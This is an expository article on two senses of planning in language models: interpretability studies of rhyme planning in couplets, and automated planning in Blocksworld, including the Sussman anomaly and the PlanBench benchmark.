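# Two senses of planning in language models: choosing a rhyme ahead and searching for a sequence of actions

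## What "planning" means in the two bodies of evidence

The word "planning" has two senses in research on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, who study the computations inside such networks, say that a model plans when it prepares for a word it will produce later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. Researchers in automated planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, use the word to mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one.

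The two literatures have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, internally represents the word "rabbit" before it writes the line of verse that ends in that word. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, partly because models at the time so often failed at puzzles about restacking blocks.

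The evidence on block-stacking has changed since 2024. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that the strongest recent models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, perform comparably to specialised planning programs on competition tasks. Any claim that language models plan badly therefore needs to include the model generation and whether the model could reason in writing.

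### How a model turns text into more text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

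One such run, from the input to a prediction of the next token, is a forward pass. The number of layers is the same in every pass, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard puzzle. To write a sentence, the model takes one token from its prediction, appends it to the text and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as

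f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where x is the prompt, f is one forward pass, fᵏ(x) is the text after k new tokens, and the dot joins a token to the end of the text.

Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its answer and takes as input as it generates the rest. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling such tokens "thoughts" because the label implies that they resemble the steps a person would take. The definition used here does not imply that resemblance.

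### The budget of dependent steps

Some computations divide into parts that can run side by side, while others form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Lindsey and colleagues traced a short chain of this kind within a single forward pass of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

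The number of layers limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence in a single pass, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. A wider network, with longer lists of numbers at each layer, can do more at once, but it can't run a longer chain of steps. Activations from earlier tokens don't lift this limit. When the model writes the tenth word of a line, it can use what it computed at the first, but each layer draws only on what the layer below it computed at those earlier positions. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. Once the model has written "Texas", for example, the next pass starts with "Texas" in its input and can use every layer to work on it.

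*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this intuition. A transformer's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without written reasoning, and writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. The paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth can use T intermediate tokens to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) can solve with T gates. Without those tokens, and with numbers of fixed precision, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows.

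The amount of text a transformer can write before answering also affects which problems it can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal consider the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another, which is closely related to planning. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers cannot solve this problem in general with no intermediate tokens, or with a number that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. A number that grows as the square of the input length is enough. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the text it writes can simulate any Turing machine by using the tokens it has written as the machine's memory.

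These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and they don't establish whether training finds that setting. Because they describe growth with input length, they also can't be used to work out how many blocks a particular model can rearrange without writing anything down. They do bear on a well-known argument against planning by language models. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. This argument is strong against a model that must answer at once, but much weaker against one that writes thousands of tokens first, because the time before the answer then grows with the text. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and counter that step-by-step prompting or training changes the original task. Perhaps it does, but the constant-time limit then applies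 to a single pass and not to everything a language model can do.

A model can also take more steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which do this by running the same layers repeatedly.

### State-space planning and search

*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) gives the example of a person inside a room with a locked door. The plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave, and it works only in that order because the person can't open the door without the keys. This example contains every element of the formal definition.

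*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) defines a planning domain as a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a function γ that gives the state γ(s, a) resulting from action a in state s. An action a applies in s only if γ(s, a) has a value. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if each action applies in turn, starting from s₀, and the final state is a goal state. State-space planning is the task of finding such a sequence.

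Listing γ state by state soon becomes impractical, because three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways and five blocks in 501. Planning researchers therefore describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it, and its effects, which hold after it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with putting down a block in Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking domain. The precondition is that the hand holds the block. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and that the hand is empty.

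In one sample problem, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, gave a valid plan of six actions that also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Its plan is acceptable in satisficing planning, where any valid plan will do, but not in optimal planning, where the plan must have the fewest actions or, if actions are weighted, the lowest total weight.

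Lecture slides from the University of Basel describe a planning problem as a graph in which the states are connected by actions, and a solution is a path to a goal state. Search means generating alternative paths, comparing them and dropping those that fail. It is needed when parts of the goal interfere with each other. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Stacking A on B first achieves half the goal, but it is a mistake because B then can't be moved until A is taken off.

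A valid plan alone is not evidence of search. A solver may remember the answer to a similar problem, or it may follow a recipe, such as putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This recipe always works in Blocksworld and requires no comparison of alternatives. Kambhampati and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, similarly distinguish knowledge about planning (which actions exist, what they require, what plans usually look like) from the ability to assemble that knowledge into an executable plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. They argue that language models have the knowledge but not this ability.

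### Planning for a later word

Interpretability researchers define planning by what a representation inside the network causes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that the word fits. For example, a model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It meets both conditions if a representation of "accountant" causes it to produce "an" as well as "accountant".

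A representation can meet one condition without meeting the other. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" may be active as early as "Texas" and may cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would probably have come next whatever the capital was, so Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as backward planning.

In rhyme planning, a model represents the rhyme or the last word of a line before writing the line, and uses that representation to write it. The rival hypothesis is improvisation, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes as writing token by token and choosing a rhyming word only on reaching the end of the line.

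Researchers define forward planning differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say a model plans forward when it creates an early representation that encodes properties of a later word, and they treat causal effects as the sign of successful planning. Nainani and colleagues set a stricter test, in which suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later word from the output. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so people who disagree about whether a model plans may partly be disagreeing about the test. Forward planning here means the causal version.

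The word "backward" can also cause confusion, because in automated planning it describes a kind of search. In regression planning, which Weld and Fox cover in their course slides, a program starts from the goal and looks for states that could come just before it, then for states before those. Backward planning in a couplet only requires that the planned word influence the words leading up to it.

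Latent planning is planning that a network carries out in its activations rather than in its text. The term specifies only where the planning happens, so it can apply to both senses. Hanna and Ameisen use it for preparing a later word. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use it for finding a path through a graph within one forward pass, a small state-space problem.

### Looking for a plan inside the network

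A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's activations, such as the word that will end the next line. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning.

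Causal evidence comes from changing a model's activations during a run and observing the output. One method, steering, adds a vector to the activations. Maar and colleagues compute this vector by taking the mean activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracting the mean for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplying the difference by 1.5. They add it at a single token of a new "sick" prompt and count how often the next line ends in a "pain" rhyme. Another method, activation patching, replaces activations with those from another run. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses patching to distinguish two findings that are easily confused. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if patching in the activations from a run with a different rhyme redirects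 the output to that rhyme.

Improvisation could also explain why an intervention changes the rhyme. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may alter the network's representation of how that word sounds, which a model needs in order to rhyme even if it improvises. The condition on intermediate words helps rule this out, because improvisation is a poor explanation if the middle of the second line also changes in a way that suits the new ending.

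### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to couplets, block puzzles, path-finding and board games:

1. Does the system represent a goal before it reaches it?
2. Does it represent the intermediate states on the way?
3. Does it compare alternatives?
4. How many dependent steps does the task need?
5. Where does the computation happen: within one forward pass, across several passes, or in written reasoning?

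Representing a goal in advance means different things in different tasks. The prompt for a block puzzle includes the goal, whereas the prompt for a couplet fixes only a rhyme sound, and the model has to choose the word. Blocksworld also has clear intermediate states, which are the arrangements that the blocks pass through. The nearest equivalent in verse is the half-written line, which is already in the model's context.

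Having several candidates active does not show that a model compares them. Lindsey and colleagues found "habit" active alongside "rabbit", but both words can be candidates for the output without the model evaluating the line each would require. The number of dependent steps in a task depends on the method, since a task that seems to require many may need only a few if there is a shortcut. So Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld, where a model can score fairly well with simple rules of thumb, and chose graphs on which no local cue reveals the answer.

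The fifth question can be hard to answer because some commercial models reason in text that users never see. To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues turned off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, so that its answer had to come from a single forward pass.

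## Choosing a rhyme word before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. If a model doesn't choose the rhyme word until it reaches the end of the line, there may be no rhyming word that fits. Choosing a word such as "rabbit" first lets the model write a line that makes sense with that word at the end. Researchers can therefore use couplets to look for an early representation of the last word and for its influence on the words before it.

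### The rabbit couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and took the model's most likely token at each step. The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that important parts of the computation behind "rabbit" took place at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise, combining information about sound and meaning at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

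To trace this computation, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons that approximates their output with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that stays inactive on most text and often responds to something a person can name, such as words that rhyme with "it". They then mapped which features raise the activity of which others on a particular prompt. In the map for this couplet, features at the end of the first line activate features for the rhyme sound, which activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

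The map describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, and repeated this at one token position after another. The last word was affected only when they made the change at the line break. This result concerns features for whole words and does not show how much the sound of "grab it" contributes from its own position. Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku study did not analyse that contribution.

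The candidate word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which made the model more likely to write "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme sound alone can't explain why the phrasing changed.

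In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but the model wrote a sensible line leading up to each. One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests the feature represents the idea of the animal as well as the word.

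Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples as proofs that a mechanism exists. The couplet shows that Haiku can choose a last word early and write towards it, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

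### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 models with public weights, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For nearly every model, the researchers tested both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They used the simpler steering vectors described in the previous section instead of transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

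The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and generated 105 first lines for each. They computed the steering vectors from 85 of each family's lines and kept the other 20 for testing. A model then wrote 1,000 second lines for each of 20 pairs of families. As it wrote, the researchers added the vector at one token, at the layer and position that worked best for that model.

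The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered models produced the original one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

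Steering can change the middle of a line without making it fit the new rhyme better, so Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line leads to its rhyme without the first. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model supply a last word. For example, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model should often write "trick" if it had prepared the line for that ending. They compared how often the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family with how often words from the other families appeared by chance. Every model scored above chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

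Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. At the line break, where Haiku's planned words had appeared, the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Consistent with this, a feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not to the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the line break in this way.

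The researchers also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the second line in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which copy information from certain earlier positions. The researchers steered the model at the line break and, in four couplets, examined a point partway through the second line where steering changed the next word. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with those from the steered run. Replacing only these outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

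In one of these couplets, the first line ends in "brick" and the model's own second line ends in "every trick". Under steering it prefers "sun and rain". The researchers measured the preference as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The score for the steered phrase minus the score for the original was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it, and 4.61 when only the two heads had their steered outputs. The share that the heads recover is therefore

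(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) ≈ 0.89.

Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. Information about the rhyme can therefore affect "every" as well as "trick". This is evidence of backward planning, though in these examples it covers the last few words of a line.

Maar and colleagues also steered models as they answered questions, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". Adding a vector at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article before it. A model steered from "eye" to "heart" wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. All 23 models showed this effect, although in Gemma2 9B the heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to it.

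### A late lookup in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets, but they did find planning over shorter distances. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and first tested whether the models chose "a" or "an" to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Their test set had 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

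In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written "a" or "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which a model can produce by default because "a" is far more common than "an". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

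There are two simpler explanations for the result. The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, most of the effect disappeared, which indicates that the "accountant" features act through other features that raise the score of the right article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that models behave similarly in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number are unlikely to form a unit.

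This preparation fails in small models, which complete the dog sentences with phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They can work out the number, but they don't use it in time to choose the right verb.

A planned noun needs to influence only one earlier word in these tasks. To test planning over a longer distance, the researchers generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had the models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound also count.

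Tracing the successful rhymes showed that the larger models start the second line with little sign of preparing a rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that respond to a line's last few tokens become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there, which raises the scores of words that rhyme.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the near-the-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than normal, sometimes with several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously completed with a rhyme. The models still wrote fluently, so the suppression had damaged the rhyming but not the rest of the line.

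At the end of each first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or about 60% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. They count this as forward planning because an early representation of the sound causes the later word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of each second line, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both and had the model complete each version while steering it towards the new rhyme. If steering had led the model to prepare the line for that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing the steered version. It produced the rhyme equally often with either version. When the researchers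 turned steering off and gave the model the steered version, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so most lines written under steering towards one rhyme could still end in another.

Steering changed the middle of the line. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered and unsteered lines diverged sooner than two lines would through random sampling alone. But the changed words did not measurably help the models reach the new rhyme, so a change in the intermediate words is not sufficient evidence of preparation.

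Hanna and Ameisen did find a few couplets in which the largest models seemed to prepare a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". To test whether such features cause preparation outside couplets, the researchers activated them during the openings of simple children's stories. In about 10% of its outputs, the 14-billion-parameter model used the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it. When steered towards "dream", a model might write that a character "had a recurring dream".

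One proposed explanation is that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, because a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to find a noun that fits its own mistake. On this account, reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model continues from its own output.

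### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* compares decoding a rhyme from a model's activations with changing the rhyme, in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, then tested them on 200 more. This word comes eight tokens after the line break on average. At the line break, the probes did much better than guessing from word frequencies, while a probe looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing that way.

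They also did better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, so the information was concentrated at the break. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The gap was clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but it could have been due to chance in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

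To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took pairs of nearly identical first lines that ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations at one position from the run with "fear" into the run with "fright" and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs and drew 20 samples from each for every layer and position.

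Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching the line break had a substantial effect. Patching it at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. Patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, because the rhyme information had moved to the line break by then. The researchers traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30.

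In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective at every layer, while patching the line break had almost no effect. Replacing the activations of all layers at the line break together produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and no more than 7% of the time in any other model. So a probe could find the rhyme at a position that had little influence on what the model wrote.

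If a first line ends in "fright", copying information about that word to the line break will help a probe predict "night", but the model may still rely on the word "fright" itself when it generates the rhyme. The researchers mention this kind of passive accumulation as a possible explanation for their probe results.

A failed patch at the line break shows only that this position does not control the rhyme by itself. The model may still use it. Patching the line break leaves the original last word available, and a model that reads both positions might follow the unchanged one. Maar and colleagues found such redundancy in Gemma3 27B by blocking attention to these positions. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either the last word or the line break, but it rhymed badly when it could attend to neither.

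The difference between a probe decoding information and the model using it matters for a broader claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, by Dong, Zhou and colleagues, that models plan their responses in advance. They trained probes on a model's activations for a prompt, and the probes predicted properties of the response before the model wrote it, including its length, the character it would choose for a story, and its final answer to a multiple-choice question.

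Some earlier work used the word "planning" more cautiously. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pal and colleagues decoded future tokens in 2023 without describing their result that way. Hanna and Ameisen credit Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) with another approach, which focuses on representations that don't help predict the very next token. This excludes information the model needs immediately anyway, but it doesn't show that the model chooses the intervening words to suit a later one.

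Hanna and Ameisen tested the story-character case by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, probes at the end of the prompt identified the coming animal fairly well, with an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 (F1 measures accuracy, and a perfect classifier scores 1). Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

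The sentences also gave little sign of preparation. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" didn't depend on the choice. The experiment is good evidence that the probed position did not determine the animal, but it can't rule out a plan spread over the rest of the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged. Llama-3 8B also responded to the intervention more than the other models did.

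### Why the papers disagree

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, but Hanna and Ameisen find no strong backward planning in couplets at 14 billion parameters. Both papers include Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The papers also measure different things.

When Maar and colleagues remove the first line, the model can no longer look up the rhyme, so any preference for the right rhyme must come from the remaining words of the second line. Their test can therefore detect a weak trace of the rhyme, even one that appears only in the last two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering the model towards the new rhyme, so it can retrieve the sound again just before the last word. Their test detects only preparation that adds something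 to this retrieval. The second line could contain a faint trace of the rhyme that makes no difference when the model can also retrieve the rhyme from the first line, so both results could be correct.

Improvisation may also contribute to the scores in the first of these tests. A model has some freedom over where to end a line, so it could continue until a rhyming word happened to fit and then stop. The words just before the rhyme would then tend to lead to it, even though the model had not chosen them for that purpose. Comparing steered with unsteered lines doesn't rule this out, because a steered model could do the same with its new rhyme.

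A larger problem with the evidence for forward planning is that even a model that improvises needs a record of how the first line sounded, as the previous section explained. If an experimenter changed that record from "brick" to "rain", the output would change predictably several words later, even though the model had decided nothing about the second line in advance. It would only have looked up a constraint that the first line had already set.

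Steering at the last word of the first line can't distinguish such a model from one that plans. Neither can patching that word, the intervention that most models in *Where's the Plan?* responded to. These experiments show that the model uses a stored representation of the sound when it chooses the rhyme. Both of the larger studies of open models define forward planning in a way that includes this, but the representation may only record how the first line ended. Whether the model has a plan depends on what else it does before it reaches the rhyme word.

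Information at the line break is somewhat better evidence, because the line break has no sound and the model must have moved the information there. But in Gemma-3-27B, the five heads identified in *Where's the Plan?* carry information from the rhyme word, and a copied sound would still just limit which words can end the next line. The patching experiment measures only whether the last word has the new rhyme. Its prompts supply the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment does not test whether the rhyme shapes the whole line.

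A better test is to switch between two words that rhyme with each other, because then a stored sound can't explain the result. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light", computing vectors from a few first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. They applied the vectors at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the share of lines ending in the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The effect was weaker than for whole rhyme families, and the experiment was small. The vectors may also have carried the general subject of the lines. Still, the result suggests that the larger model represents something more specific than a sound, and the researchers think that planning for particular words may emerge as models grow.

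The Haiku experiment meets the same requirement more fully. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit", which has the same rhyme, and changed the phrasing of the line. Injecting "green" made it write lines that led to "green", even when that broke the rhyme. Neither result would occur if the model only looked up the first line's sound late in the second line. Haiku is therefore the best evidence that a model can choose a word and write towards it, although it comes from a few selected examples in one closed model. There is broad evidence that the open models store a rhyme and use it, sometimes a few words before the end of the line, but much less evidence that they choose the last word before they begin the line.

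### The five questions applied to couplets

In at least some poems, Haiku represents a particular word as its goal before it reaches that word. In most of the open models, the required sound is the only thing researchers have shown to be present before the second line begins and to affect what the model writes. The sound is closer to the statement of a problem than to a chosen solution, since many words satisfy it and the model can postpone choosing one until the line is nearly complete.

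None of the experiments found representations of intermediate states. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, but nobody has shown that Haiku represented "His hunger was like a" as a stage it would pass through on the way to "rabbit". The target could influence each word separately as the model writes it, in which case the model would need to represent only the target and the text so far.

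There is also little evidence that models compare alternatives. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku used "habit" instead. This shows that it had a second candidate available, but not that it had compared the lines the two words would require.

Choosing a later word in advance appears to require only a few steps, each depending on the one before. In Haiku's case, the model goes from the ending of the first line to a rhyme sound, then to a candidate word, then to a comparison, and then to "like". To choose the article before "accountant", it has to go from the description to the noun, and then to "an". A longer second line need not add steps to the rhyme example, because the model can reuse the same stored target for each word.

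The model computes the rhyme in its activations over several forward passes, without written reasoning. Haiku forms its candidate words while processing the line break, and later passes can read them through attention. In Qwen-3, the important step comes near the end of the second line, when attention retrieves the rhyme sound from the first. Both models need a target and a context that suits it, but they do not have to track how each action changes the situation, as they would when moving blocks, where lifting one block determines which others they can move next.

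## Block-stacking tests and the claim that language models cannot plan

In Blocksworld, every action changes which actions are possible next. Slaney and Thiébaux note in *Blocks World* that planning researchers have used it as an example far more than any other domain since the 1960s, although it has little practical use. From 2022 it was also a common test of language models, and their low scores were some of the main evidence for the claim that these models can't plan.

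### One problem, action by action

Block C is on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. Six actions are enough:

| Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
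| Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No plan is shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

A solver might instead try to achieve one half of the goal and then the other. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, which takes four actions. The other half of the goal requires B to be on C, but B is now under A. The solver has to undo its own work by moving A to the table, then move B onto C and return A to B, for a total of ten actions.

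Starting with "B on C" also takes ten actions. The first two put B on C, but C is still on A, which should be at the top of the tower. The other eight take the tower apart and rebuild it. The six-action plan interleaves the two halves of the goal. It frees A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with this problem and Gerald Sussman with popularizing it. The problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, exposed a weakness in early 1970s planning programs that pursued the parts of a goal one at a time.

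### The number of arrangements

One way to avoid such mistakes is to search through the possible arrangements, but their number grows quickly. The number of ways to arrange n blocks into towers is

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ C(n−1, k−1) · n!/k!,

where k is the number of towers and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k−1 things from n−1. To see why, line up the blocks in one of n! orders and cut the line into k towers at k−1 of the n−1 gaps. Dividing by k! removes duplicates, since it doesn't matter where on the table each tower stands. For three blocks, the sum is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. The entry *Number of "sets of lists"* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 58,941,091 for ten blocks and about 3.3 × 10²⁰ for twenty.

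A computer can examine the 501 arrangements of five blocks almost instantly, but examining 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements would take far too long. A program that solves large problems therefore needs a better method than checking every arrangement.

### Valid plans are easy and shortest plans are hard

Putting every block on the table before building is enough for satisficing planning. Gupta and Nau show that this method takes at most two moves per block, and that the time needed to compute the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The method produces the six-action plan above, so a solver that uses it can handle the textbook example of interfering goals without search.

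Gupta and Nau also describe a rule that wastes fewer moves. The solver moves a clear block straight to its final position when possible, and otherwise puts a misplaced clear block on the table. This rule never uses more than twice the minimum number of moves, and it doesn't compare alternative plans either.

Optimal planning is much harder because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A can't go to E while D is there, and D can't go to C while A is there, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. Either will do here, but in a large problem a block may belong to several deadlocks, and moving the right block to the table can break all of them at once. Gupta and Nau prove that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every problem, and most computer scientists doubt that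 one exists. Even so, Slaney and Thiébaux report that their program for finding optimal plans copes well with up to about 150 blocks.

### How PlanBench tests a model

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to test language models with the tools of automated planning. A program generates random problems, and templates turn them into English. The prompt lists the four actions and their restrictions, gives one solved example and ends with a new problem. The model writes its plan with one action per line, and a program converts it into formal notation.

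A plan validator called VAL then checks whether the actions are possible in that order and whether they achieve the goal. Any valid plan passes, even if it differs from the one that the benchmark's own planner, Fast Downward, found. The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans have 2 to 16 actions. PlanBench also has 285 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane.

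Only two of the benchmark's eight tasks require the model to solve a new planning problem in the usual sense. The first requires any valid plan, and the second requires an optimal one. GPT-4 succeeded on 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems in the first task and 33% in the second, while InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded on 6.8% and 5.8%. The other tasks test related skills, such as checking a plan, adapting to an unexpected change or recognising a reworded goal.

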